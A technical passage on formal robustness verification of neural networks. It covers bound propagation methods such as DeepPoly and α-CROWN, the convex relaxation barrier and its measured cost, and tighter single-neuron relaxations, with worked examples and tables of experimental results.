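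| CIFAR-10, 62,464 hidden units | 0.008 | 33% in 46 s | 40% in 331 s |

The percentages are out of the correctly classified images among the first 100 test images, so they are not certified accuracies. The times are averages per image. DeepPoly is slower here because the zonotope representation makes better use of the sparsity of convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer. DeepZ takes longer at larger radii because more ReLUs are unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol.

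DeepPoly was not more precise than DeepZ in every test, although Singh and colleagues summarise it as always more precise than its competitors. DeepZ proved one percentage point more in the second row, and slightly more at radii up to 0.1 on a smaller MNIST network. At radius 0.12 on that network, DeepPoly was well ahead, with 70% against 53%. The exceptions all come from networks trained with DiffAI, which uses zonotopes to make networks certifiable. This training may have favoured DeepZ, though the examples with g show that such exceptions could arise without it.

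Speed also made new kinds of certificate possible. One small ℓ∞ ball can't cover a range of rotations, so Singh and colleagues split the angles from −45 to 65 degrees into 220 slices of half a degree, enclosed each slice's images in a box, and ran DeepPoly on each box. In about eight minutes, they proved that a small network recognised one handwritten three at every angle in the range, even with each pixel perturbed by up to 0.001.

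### Rounding

If a computer rounds a slope or an offset in the wrong direction, a bounding line can cross the ReLU it is supposed to bound. DeepZ therefore stores each coefficient as a small interval. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and adds an error term because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions.

DeepPoly also uses intervals as coefficients to account for floating-point rounding. If a coefficient's interval includes both negative and positive numbers during backward substitution, the verifier can't choose a line by the coefficient's sign, so it uses the neuron's lower and upper limits for that term. Singh and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin and Reluplex don't protect against rounding errors and are therefore unsound for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic.

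### Letting the computer choose the slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly cannot use extra computing time to tighten their bounds. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which extends bound propagation to networks whose ReLUs a verifier has split into cases, mentions this as a weakness of both. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced α-CROWN in *Fast and Complete*. It uses extra time to tighten the bounds by treating the slopes as adjustable parameters.

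Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can search for the slopes that give the highest lower bound on the margin:

max over α of [ min over x in the ball of L(x, α) ],

where L(x, α) is the linear expression that backward substitution produces. The inner minimum has the closed formula given above. For the outer maximum, α-CROWN uses gradient ascent. It computes the bound, works out how the bound would change with each slope, moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that raises it, and resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1. Software for training neural networks already computes such gradients automatically on GPUs.

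For g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, the bound is −|α − 0.5|. Gradient ascent from a slope of α = 0 or α = 1 moves α towards 0.5 and raises the bound from −0.5 to 0. For ReLU(x) alone, the bound is −α, so gradient ascent moves the slope to 0. The two functions need different slopes for the same ReLU on the same interval, so no fixed rule based on l and u can give the best bound for both.

Gradient ascent may not reach the best slopes, but this affects only the tightness of the bound. The certificate is valid at every step, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

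With l and u fixed, the tightest bound that any choice of slopes can give is the same as the bound from the linear program with triangles. An LP solver proves its minimum correct by giving each constraint a weight and adding them up. Averaging y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z with weights 1 − α and α gives y ≥ αz, so the weights in the solver's proof correspond to a choice of slopes. Xu and colleagues credit this equivalence to Salman and colleagues.

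α-CROWN can even beat an LP verifier, because it can improve l and u along the way. Suppose g feeds a second ReLU and the output is g − ReLU(g), which is always 0. With slope 0 or 1 in the first layer, the computed range of g is [−0.5, 0.5], so the second ReLU looks unstable. An LP that takes this range as given relaxes the second ReLU to a triangle and finds a minimum of −0.25. With slope 0.5, the range of g becomes [0, 0.5], the second ReLU is stable and the bound is exactly 0. A linear program can't make this improvement by itself, because l and u appear in products and quotients in the chord formula, and treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

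Xu and colleagues observed the same effect on a real network. The bound with heuristic slopes started far below the LP's, but gradient ascent soon raised it past the LP bound. A new LP built from the improved l and u gave a slightly tighter bound than either. α-CROWN is still limited by the triangle relaxation, but its triangles are smaller than those of an LP verifier that computes l and u with a fast method and then keeps them fixed.

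In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the α,β-CROWN verifier's team gave this advantage as its reason for not tightening bounds with an LP solver. The team did use mixed-integer programming to tighten l and u for as many neurons as the time limit allowed.

Each gradient step requires another full round of backward substitution, but on a GPU the whole optimisation can still be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program. Xu and colleagues tested α-CROWN inside a complete verifier that splits ReLUs into cases. On the easiest set of CIFAR-10 problems, an LP-based verifier with a similar splitting rule needed on average 585 cases and 522 seconds per problem. Their verifier needed 2,589 cases but only 12 seconds, because it handled each case almost 200 times faster.

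### Optimisable relaxations in 2026

Recent work has extended adjustable slopes to other activation functions. Modern networks often use smooth functions such as GELU, found in GPT and BERT, for which the valid lines are less obvious than for a ReLU. Kern and colleagues let the optimiser pick any slope m and then compute how far the line has to move to be valid. For an upper line on a function f, the required offset is

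b(m) = max over x between l and u of [ f(x) − mx ].

The line mx + b(m) then touches f from above. The lower line uses the minimum instead of the maximum. For a ReLU, the lower offset is 0 for every slope between 0 and 1, which gives the lower lines of α-CROWN. The upper offset at slope u/(u − l) gives the chord.

For functions such as tanh, the maximum is at l, at u or at a point where the slope of f equals m, so the verifier only has to check a few points. For less convenient functions, the method encloses f between two piecewise linear curves once, before the optimisation starts, and uses those curves to decide how far to shift each line. This saves time because gradient ascent changes the slopes at every step, and proving each new line sound from scratch would be far too slow. Kern and colleagues verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as the best existing methods. Their relaxations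 took 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN for the same functions.

In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) needed adjustable lower-bound slopes for a neural network that decodes images sent over a radio link. The network uses parametric ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a learned number instead of setting them to zero. When that number is between 0 and 1, the lower bound's slope can take any value from that number to 1. An ordinary ReLU is the case where the number is 0. Replacing the parametric ReLUs with ordinary ones would have made the network easier to verify but lowered image quality by up to about two decibels. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) addresses the size of the computation by spreading it over several GPUs.

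Better slopes can only remove part of the error. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the looseness caused by the choice of lines in a layer from the looseness caused by the set of pre-activations over which those lines must be valid. It shows that α-CROWN loses nothing through its lines if the pre-activations can take every value in the box given by l and u. All its remaining error in a layer comes from using this box instead of the smaller set that the network can reach. For perturbations limited by Euclidean distance, the difference can be large, since a box around a ball in n dimensions reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does. SDP-CROWN reduces this error by bounding the pre-activations with an ellipsoid as well as the box.

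The maximum example shows the same limitation. The upper bound of 1.5 on f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) comes from the chord alone. DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and α-CROWN all use that chord, so they all return 1.5, and changing the lower slope cannot tighten the bound.

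## Why is the triangle called a barrier, and how much does it cost?

The upper bound of 1.5 on the maximum of two inputs is a small case of a general limit. Salman and colleagues proved that this limit can't be passed by any verifier in a family that included every LP-based verifier they knew of in 2019. The word "barrier" covers both this proof and their measurements, which showed that the limit was far from the exact answer on most of the networks they tested.

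### The layerwise framework

To find the exact minimum margin, a verifier has to search all the values that satisfy z = Wx + b at every affine layer and y = σ(z) at every activation σ, starting from inputs in the ball. The framework keeps the affine equations and replaces each activation equation with two inequalities:

σ_low(z) ≤ y ≤ σ_up(z), for every z between l and u.

The lower function must be convex (a segment joining two points of its graph never goes below the graph), and the upper function must be concave (such a segment never goes above the graph). The region between them is then convex, and the relaxed minimum is never higher than the true one.

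Any pair of functions gives a valid relaxation as long as the activation σ stays between them. The tightest pair is the largest convex function that never exceeds σ and the smallest concave function that never falls below it. For a ReLU, this pair gives the triangle, and the relaxed problem is a linear program. For tanh, the region has partly curved sides, so the problem is convex but not linear.

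With l and u fixed, no other choice of regions in the framework gives a tighter bound than the triangles. Every other permitted region contains the triangle, so the verifier minimises the margin over a larger set.

The remaining choice is l and u. The best verifier in the framework uses the tightest values the framework can prove, computed one layer at a time. Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first layer. For each later layer, the verifier minimises and maximises every neuron's input over the linear program built from the preceding triangles. If another method in the framework has l and u that are no tighter up to some layer, its regions contain these triangles, so its bounds on the next layer can't be tighter either. By induction, its bound on the margin can't be tighter.

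Optimisation researchers call this procedure optimisation-based bound tightening. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, point out that the barrier is equivalent to running the procedure with linear programs. One pass from the first layer to the last is enough, because the later layers rule out nothing in the earlier ones. The later l and u already account for every value that the program allows in the early layers, so all of those values can continue through the later layers.

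There is a small loophole. Suppose we want to prove that f = max(x₁, x₂) stays below 1.4 on the unit square. Triangles only give f ≤ 1.5. But Ehlers's verifier adds the condition it is checking, so here it would look only for inputs with f ≥ 1.4. The chord gives f ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, so such an input must have x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8. Neither input exceeds 1, so x₁ − x₂ must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. A new triangle on this shorter interval gives

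f ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 0.2)/2 ≤ 1.1,

which contradicts f ≥ 1.4 and proves the property. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is not a valid bound for the whole square, only for inputs that might violate the property. The framework requires l and u to hold for every input in the ball, so its limit does not apply here. The price is a fresh set of linear programs for every property.

### Why duality does not help

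Some verifiers work with the Lagrangian dual of the relaxed problem rather than solving the relaxed problem directly. The dual replaces a constraint with a weighted penalty for violating it. Any penalty weight gives a valid bound, because values that satisfy the constraint are still allowed and incur no penalty. The verifier then searches for the weight that gives the tightest bound.

One could apply this idea to the relaxed problem, as Wong and Kolter did, or to the original problem with its real ReLUs, as Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in 2018. The second option looks more promising, since it involves no relaxation at all. The example of the maximum shows what happens. Keep y = ReLU(z) exactly, drop the equation z = x₁ − x₂, and charge a price μ for breaking it. The upper bound on f is then

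max of [ x₂ + ReLU(z) + μ(x₁ − x₂ − z) ],

where x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1 and z runs independently from −1 to 1. The inputs and z no longer constrain each other, so the expression splits into two separate problems:

max of [ μx₁ + (1 − μ)x₂ ] + max of [ ReLU(z) − μz ].

For μ between 0 and 1, the first maximum is always 1. The second is the larger of μ, reached at z = −1, and 1 − μ, reached at z = 1. With μ = 0 the bound is 2, the same as IBP's. The best bound is 1.5, at μ = ½. Values of μ below 0 or above 1 give bounds above 2.

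So the dual of the exact problem gives the same bound as the triangle, although the triangle doesn't appear in the calculation. Once the Lagrange multiplier has removed the constraint linking the neurons, the second maximum can be solved separately for each ReLU, by maximising a linear function of z and y over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same maximum over the graph as over its convex hull, which is the triangle.

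Salman and colleagues prove this in general. Their Theorem 4.1 establishes strong duality for the relaxed problem, so the best dual multipliers give exactly the relaxed minimum. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that the dual of the original problem gives the same bound as the dual of the tightest relaxation. It follows (Corollary 4.3) that solving the tightest relaxation and solving the dual of the original problem yield the same number. The result holds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and max-pooling over separate windows.

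The textbook proof of strong duality needs a point that strictly satisfies every inequality (Slater's condition), and such a point may not exist here. For example, if a neuron's weights are all zero and its bias is −1, its input is always −1. With computed bounds of −1 and 1, that input sits at the tip of the triangle, where the upper and lower sides meet, so no output lies strictly between them. Salman and colleagues avoid the condition by assuming that the bounding functions have limited steepness, as the sides of a triangle do.

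Duality is still useful in practice because a dual method gives a valid bound even if it is stopped early. If a solver for the relaxed problem itself is stopped early, its current value may be above the true minimum and so not a valid lower bound. For activations such as tanh, the dual is also easier to write down than the curved region.

### Which methods lie below the limit?

Salman and colleagues place the following methods in the framework. The last two rows describe verifiers from their own experiments.

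| Method | Region for each unstable ReLU | Source of l and u |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin | Parallelogram | The same method, layer by layer |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | Chord and one lower line | The same method, layer by layer |
| Wong and Kolter | Chord and one lower line, seen from the dual | The same method, layer by layer |
| LP-LAST | Triangle, for the final margin only | Wong and Kolter's method |
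| LP-ALL | Triangle | A linear program for every bound |

Wong and Kolter's method sets the linear program's dual variables by a formula instead of searching for the best values. It computes them backwards through the layers, which is the same calculation as backward substitution. The slope of the lower line corresponds to the free dual variable. Setting this slope to u/(u − l) gives Fast-Lin's bounds, and setting it by CROWN's rule gives CROWN's. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes bound propagation in general as a quick way to get a lower bound on the linear program's optimum.

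α-CROWN came later and needs more care. The linear program that it beat in the tests of Xu and colleagues had fixed l and u from a fast method, as LP-LAST does. It cannot beat LP-ALL. Each of its bounds is at best equal to a linear program with the same l and u, and those l and u are themselves at best equal to LP-ALL's. In the earlier example g − ReLU(g), LP-ALL would have found the same range for g and the same exact answer.

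α-CROWN can reach the limit in principle, as Zhao and colleagues note, but in practice it usually falls short. Optimising all the slopes together is a non-convex problem, so gradient ascent may settle on a worse solution. There are also too many slopes, because every intermediate bound would need its own set, making on the order of L²d² slopes for L layers of d neurons. *Beta-CROWN* lets the neurons of a layer share their slopes, which cuts this to about L²d. For 7 layers of 1,024 neurons, the number falls from around 50 million to around 50,000. After optimising the slopes, Xu and colleagues got a slightly tighter bound from a new linear program, which shows that their optimised bound had not reached the limit.

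### Solving every linear program

The limit matters little if it is close to the exact answer. To measure the gap, Salman and colleagues ran LP-ALL on ReLU networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. LP-ALL first finds the tightest bounds l and u for every hidden neuron and then minimises the margin against each rival class.

"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" estimates that, at ten seconds per linear program, ten images would take about 11 days on a network with 10,000 neurons. The programs for neurons in the same layer are independent, so a cluster of 1,000 machines could solve them in parallel. The whole study ran around 100 million jobs and took more than 22 CPU-years. This is too slow for certifying images in practice, but the purpose was to learn what a perfect method within the framework could achieve before anyone put more work into approaching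 it.

The fast baseline, LP-GREEDY, was the version of Wong and Kolter's algorithm that gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin and DeepZ. CROWN's bounds were already tighter than these on the networks Zhang and colleagues tested, so the improvement from LP-GREEDY to LP-ALL probably overstates how much bounds could still be tightened in 2019.

Some of the networks were trained normally. Others had PGD training, which uses adversarial examples found by the PGD attack. The rest were trained to minimise an error bound computed with Wong and Kolter's relaxation, so their training favoured networks that are easy to certify.

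### Robust error on MNIST

The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within the radius. An attack gives a lower bound on it, since every successful attack is a proven failure. A verifier gives an upper bound, equal to 100% minus the certified accuracy. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which models each ReLU exactly, gives both bounds. The two bounds are equal if the solver finishes every image within the one-hour time limit.

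The table shows results for a small network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. For PGD and relaxation training, each row uses a separate network trained at that row's radius.

| Training | Radius | Found by PGD | MILP | Upper limit, LP-ALL | Upper limit, LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
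| PGD | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Relaxation | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Relaxation | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the PGD-trained network at radius 0.1, replacing the fast method with the best possible one lowers the upper limit on robust error by less than 10 points. The true robust error is between 16.25% and 34.37%, so the best method's limit is still 27 to 45 points too high, entirely because of the triangles. The range is wide because the MILP solver ran out of time on many images.

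The comparison is cleaner at radius 0.03, where the solver settled almost every case. The true robust error of the PGD-trained network is at most 5.78%, while the upper bound from LP-ALL is about 10%. So the barrier loosens the bound even for a network with 200 hidden neurons and a small radius, and the gap grows quickly with the radius.

The results are very different for networks trained on the relaxation. At radius 0.1, the exact robust error is 14.45% and LP-ALL gives an upper limit of 17.24%, less than 3 points higher. At radius 0.3, the difference is only about a third of a point. LP-ALL also removes most of the faster method's overestimate there, lowering the upper limit from 66.85% to 60.17%. But that network is a poor classifier, misclassifying 39.22% of the unperturbed test images.

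### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest radius that each method could certify and the smallest at which PGD still found an adversarial example. They used binary search on larger networks, but only on ten images from each dataset, because LP-ALL was so expensive. Here are some of the mean radii, in thousandths:

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD | PGD ÷ LP-ALL |
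|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Normal | 15.0 | 16.3 | 18.9 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | PGD | 73.4 | 77.1 | 85.9 | 155.2 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Relaxation | 153.2 | 160.8 | 160.8 | 226.7 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 100 | PGD | 41.7 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 81.2 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 9 hidden layers of 100 | PGD | 19.4 | 21.1 | 25.4 | 94.6 | 3.7 |
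| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Normal | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 20.1 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | PGD | 24.3 | 26.5 | 27.6 | 37.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Relaxation | 67.3 | 72.3 | 77.8 | 157.0 | 2.0 |

On MNIST, the attack radii of normally trained and PGD-trained networks were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii. For networks trained on the relaxation, the factor was below 1.5. Salman and colleagues give a range of 1.5 to 2 for CIFAR-10, though the ratios of the mean radii in their results run from about 1.4 to 2.4. Training on the relaxation did not clearly narrow the gap on CIFAR-10. Untrained networks with random weights had similar gaps, so ordinary training does not create the looseness.

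On the normally trained small MNIST network, LP-ALL certified a radius 26% larger than LP-GREEDY's, but it would have needed one 250% larger to match the attack.

Deeper networks seem to have worse ratios, but not always. Among the PGD-trained fully connected networks in the table, the ratio rises from 1.9 with two hidden layers to 3.7 with nine. After normal training, the shallower of two convolutional networks had a ratio of 2.3 and the deeper one had 4.9, but after PGD training both had a ratio of about 1.7. With only ten images per network, I would not read much into any single comparison.

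Comparing LP-LAST with LP-ALL shows how much the intermediate bounds matter. For the nine-layer network, solving the final linear program exactly adds 1.7 thousandths to the radius, and also computing l and u exactly adds another 4.3 thousandths. Small differences between the two columns mean little, because the search stopped once it was within 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius.

Some of the gap might also come from adversarial examples that PGD missed. On the small networks of the first experiment, PGD missed few of the failures that the MILP solver could find, but no such check exists for the larger networks.

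### What the barrier means for a user

Suppose LP-ALL is used to check the PGD-trained network on 10,000 test images at radius 0.1. LP-ALL certifies 3,841 of them. Another 1,625 are known failures, either because the network misclassifies them or because an adversarial example exists. The other 4,534 remain undecided. At least 2,722 of these are robust, since MILP certifies that many more images than LP-ALL. A faster computer or a better LP solver would not change the result for any of them.

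For this network, an undecided image is therefore more likely to be robust than not. But the linear program can't identify which undecided images are robust, so a user who needs a guarantee has to treat them all as uncertified or spend more computation on a stronger method.

The barrier can also distort comparisons between networks. At radius 0.1, LP-ALL's upper limits on the robust error differ by 44 points between the PGD-trained network and the one trained on the relaxation. The true difference is between 2 and 20 points, so the second network is more robust at this radius, but most of its apparent advantage comes from being easier to certify. Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier, so comparing two networks with an incomplete verifier may mostly show how easily the verifier can certify each one.

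These figures are from 2019 and cover relaxation alone. Current complete verifiers such as α,β-CROWN combine bound propagation with splitting into cases, so they can decide inputs that a single relaxation leaves undecided. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes α,β-CROWN's design. How much the barrier matters also depends on the application, since a loose bound may be good enough if the margins are large.

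### Where the looseness comes from

Salman and colleagues list three possible sources of error in the framework.

The first source of error is the box given by l and u, which includes combinations of pre-activations that no input can produce. Chiu and colleagues call this error geometric loss, and it is the entire error in the example of the maximum. Semidefinite relaxations and joint relaxations of several neurons can reduce it by accounting for how neurons interact.

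The second is the build-up of errors in l and u from layer to layer. Zhao and colleagues measured how many neurons this affects on a set of MNIST verification problems. On average, 634 ReLUs looked unstable with IBP's bounds, 302 with CROWN's and 269 with α-CROWN's, but only 102 with bounds computed by mixed-integer programs. So well over half of the ReLUs that α-CROWN relaxed were actually stable. Zhao and colleagues did not run LP-ALL, which might also have identified some of these stable neurons, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to the barrier itself.

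The third source is the unstable ReLUs, since each one the verifier relaxes can add error. Branch and bound removes this error by splitting the ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case.

The three sources overlap. If no ReLU is unstable, the linear program is exact, whatever the box or the depth of the network. Training that penalises a loose bound can therefore push the weights towards values that make the bound tight, and the rows for relaxation training show how well this can work on MNIST. This training also helped the exact solver, which finished every image for those networks within its time limit.

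Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier need not be a problem for someone who can choose the network. They cite Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks with IBP, the loosest method, and after careful tuning reached the best verified accuracy of the time. Salman and colleagues still expected tighter estimates to lead to better results in all cases, though IBP's success was already a reason to doubt this for training.

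## Can a single neuron be relaxed more tightly than the triangle?

The upper bound of 1.5 on f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) comes from the corner (1, 1) of the unit square, where the chord allows the ReLU an output of 0.5. The ReLU's real outputs are 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), so a convex relaxation has to allow their average, 0.5, at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). It doesn't have to allow 0.5 at (1, 1), because a corner of a square is never the average of other points in the square. A convex hull taken over x₁ and x₂ is therefore exact at that corner.

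The triangle gives the same bounds on y at the centre and the corner, because it relates y only to the sum z and not to the inputs that produced z. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) instead took the convex hull of the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, to get stronger constraints for exact solvers. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues adapted the idea to fast incomplete verifiers. The method still relaxes one neuron at a time, but the convex barrier doesn't apply to it because the framework of Salman and colleagues only covers bounds on y that are functions of z.

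### The hull over a neuron's inputs

Consider a neuron with n inputs,

y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where each x_i can lie anywhere between known limits L_i and U_i. These inputs are the outputs of the previous layer or, in the first layer, the network's own inputs. Theorem 1 of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues gives the convex hull of all the points (x₁, …, xₙ, y) that satisfy this equation within the box. It uses the following symbols:

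- p_i is the end of the i-th interval that makes w_ix_i smallest. It is L_i for a positive weight and U_i for a negative one.
- q_i is the opposite end, which makes w_ix_i largest.
- I is any set of inputs, and h is a single input outside I.
- ℓ(I) is the value of the weighted sum, including b, when the inputs in I are at their p ends and all the others are at their q ends.

With every input at its q end, the sum takes its largest value, ℓ(∅). With every input at its p end, it takes its smallest. These are the values that interval arithmetic gives for u and l. If they show that the ReLU is stable, the neuron needs no relaxation. Otherwise, the hull consists of all points in the box with y ≥ 0, y ≥ w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and

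y ≤ Σ w_i(x_i − p_i) + ℓ(I)(x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. This last inequality must hold for every pair (I, h) such that ℓ(I) is at least 0 but adding h to I makes it negative. Inputs with zero weight play no role. The two lower sides are the same as the triangle's, so the only change is that a family of inequalities replaces the chord.

Each inequality corresponds to a walk from one corner of the box to the opposite one. The walk starts with every input at its p end, where the sum is negative and the ReLU returns 0. The inputs then move to their q ends one at a time, in any order. Each move raises the sum, and h is the input whose move takes the sum from negative to zero or above. The output is 0 before this move and ℓ(I) after it, where I contains the inputs that have not moved yet. Each later move raises the output by the full w_i(q_i − p_i). The right-hand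 side of the inequality is the linear function that equals the ReLU's output at every corner on this walk.

This linear function is also at least as large as the ReLU's output at the corners that the walk misses. Because the ReLU is convex, moving an input raises the output at least as much when other inputs have already moved. To reach a missed corner, we move only some of the inputs, and skipping the others means that each move raises the output by no more than it did on the walk. Since a convex function minus a linear one reaches its maximum at a corner, the linear function is at least as large as the output everywhere in the box.

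### The exact maximum

In the two-input example, the weights are 1 and −1, b is 0 and both inputs run from 0 to 1. So p₁ = 0, q₁ = 1, p₂ = 1 and q₂ = 0, which gives

ℓ(∅) = 1, ℓ({1}) = 0, ℓ({2}) = 0 and ℓ({1, 2}) = −1.

Only two pairs meet the condition. With I = {1} and h = 2, the inequality is y ≤ x₁. With I = {2} and h = 1, it is y ≤ 1 − x₂. The term with h disappears from both because ℓ(I) is 0. Adding x₂ to both sides of the second inequality gives

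f = x₂ + y ≤ x₂ + 1 − x₂ = 1,

which is the exact maximum.

The old chord, y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, is the average of the two new inequalities. At the centre of the square, all three cap y at 0.5. At (1, 1), the chord still caps y at 0.5, but y ≤ 1 − x₂ caps it at 0.

### How large can the gain be?

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the advantage over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, using an example from Anderson and colleagues. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and half are at 1 and half at −1. The sum is 0, so the ReLU returns 0. The triangle's upper edge is the chord from −100 to 100, which allows an output of 50 here. The convex hull over the inputs allows only 0, because this point is a corner of the input box. With n inputs between −γ and γ, the difference is nγ/2.

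The gain disappears at the center of the box, where all 100 inputs are 0. Both relaxations allow an output of 50 there, because this point is the average of a corner where the output is 0 and one where it is 100. Anderson and colleagues note that the triangle is particularly weak near the boundary of the box. How much the new inequalities improve a final bound therefore depends on where in the box the relaxed problem has its optimum.

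The new hull can even be looser than the triangle if the triangle has better values of l and u. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer that computes

r = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) and s = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1).

The output is 2·ReLU(2s − r − 2) − ReLU(s − 2r), and its true minimum is −1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 3 for s − 2r by taking r = 0 and s = 3, which can't occur together because s is 3 only when r is 1. A linear program with triangles in the first layer lowers the limit to 2.25. Theorem 1 by itself can't use this better limit, because it uses only the separate intervals for r and s. The resulting lower bound on the output is −1.2857, which is looser than the −1.2273 from the triangles. Keeping the triangle's inequalities, with the best available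 l and u, alongside the new ones fixes this.

### Too many inequalities to list

The hull needs one inequality for each edge of the box along which the weighted sum changes sign. With d nonzero weights, there are at least d of them and at most

⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Take 100 inputs between 0 and 1, all with weight 1. If the bias is −0.5, the hull needs only 100 inequalities. If it is −50, it needs about 5 × 10³⁰.

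One way around this is to give every neuron its own copy of its inputs, split into one part for the "off" case and one for the "on" case. This describes the same hull with few constraints, but the number of variables grows with the number of weights. A layer of 1,000 neurons, each with 1,000 inputs, needs about a million variables instead of 1,000. Anderson and colleagues found that this growth quickly became a burden.

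They chose to leave the new inequalities out at first and add only the ones that the current solution violates. Finding these is easy. For a given point, let

t_i = (x_i − p_i)/(q_i − p_i)

be the fraction of the way that input i has moved from its p end to its q end. Sort the inputs from the smallest t_i to the largest and put them into I in this order for as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above 0. The first input that would make it negative is h. The resulting pair gives the lowest limit on y at this point, so if the point satisfies this inequality, it satisfies the whole family.

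To see why sorting works, let v_i be w_i(q_i − p_i), the most that input i can add to the sum. The right-hand side of each inequality is then the sum of v_it_i over I, plus ℓ(I)t_h. The coefficients of the t_i add up to ℓ(∅), and none is larger than its v_i. Finding the lowest limit is therefore like buying ℓ(∅) units of a good from several suppliers, where supplier i has v_i units in stock at a price of t_i each. The total is lowest when the buyer starts with the cheapest supplier and moves to the next cheapest until the order is complete. Sorting n inputs takes on the order of n log n steps, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that a method based on weighted medians needs only about n.

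Anderson and colleagues added a few rounds of inequalities, which sped up the commercial solver Gurobi by orders of magnitude on exact verification of MNIST networks.

### FastC2V and OptC2V

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two incomplete verifiers on the new inequalities. FastC2V (the name stands for "cut to verify") is a form of backward substitution, which allows only one upper line per ReLU. The difficulty is to choose one line from a family that may be exponentially large, and FastC2V does it in four steps:

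1. Run the backward substitution of DeepPoly. This gives a bound and a network input at which the final linear expression reaches it.
2. Starting from this input, compute a value for every neuron, but replace each ReLU with the line that the substitution used for it. The result is the point in the relaxation that produced the bound.
3. At each unstable ReLU, find the new inequality that this point violates most. If there is one, use it as the upper line instead of the chord.
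4. Run the backward substitution again and keep the better of the two bounds.

In a small example with four ReLUs, interval arithmetic bounds the output by 4.5 and DeepPoly by 4, while the true maximum is 3. At the point where DeepPoly's relaxation reaches 4, the last ReLU's output is 1.5, although the real ReLU would return 0.5 for the same inputs. The most violated inequality limits this output to 4/3, and the second substitution lowers the bound to 23/6, or about 3.83. In the experiments, further rounds of swapping after the first didn't help, possibly because each new line is tighter than the chord in some parts of the box but looser in others.

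OptC2V uses an LP solver, so it can keep the triangle and add as many of the new inequalities as needed. For each bound, it first solves the linear program with triangles. It then runs three rounds of adding the most violated inequality for every earlier ReLU and solving again. In theory, optimising over the complete hulls takes only polynomial time despite the number of inequalities, because the ellipsoid method needs only a fast way to find a violated one. The implementation uses the simplex method, which lacks this guarantee but is faster in practice.

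The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified, with the average time per image. The "triangle LP" corresponds to LP-ALL, so it represents the convex barrier. The last column counts the correctly classified images for which a gradient-based attack found no adversarial example, and no sound verifier can verify more images than this.

| Network, radius | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | RefineZono | kPoly | Ceiling |
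|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100, 0.026 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (50.5 s) | 429 (136.7 s) | 312 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST 9x100, 0.026 | 182 (1.4 s) | 269 (19.3 s) | 223 (385.6 s) | 384 (759.4 s) | 304 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST 6x200, 0.015 | 292 (2.4 s) | 477 (25.2 s) | 344 (218.2 s) | 601 (402.8 s) | 341 | 574 | 901 |
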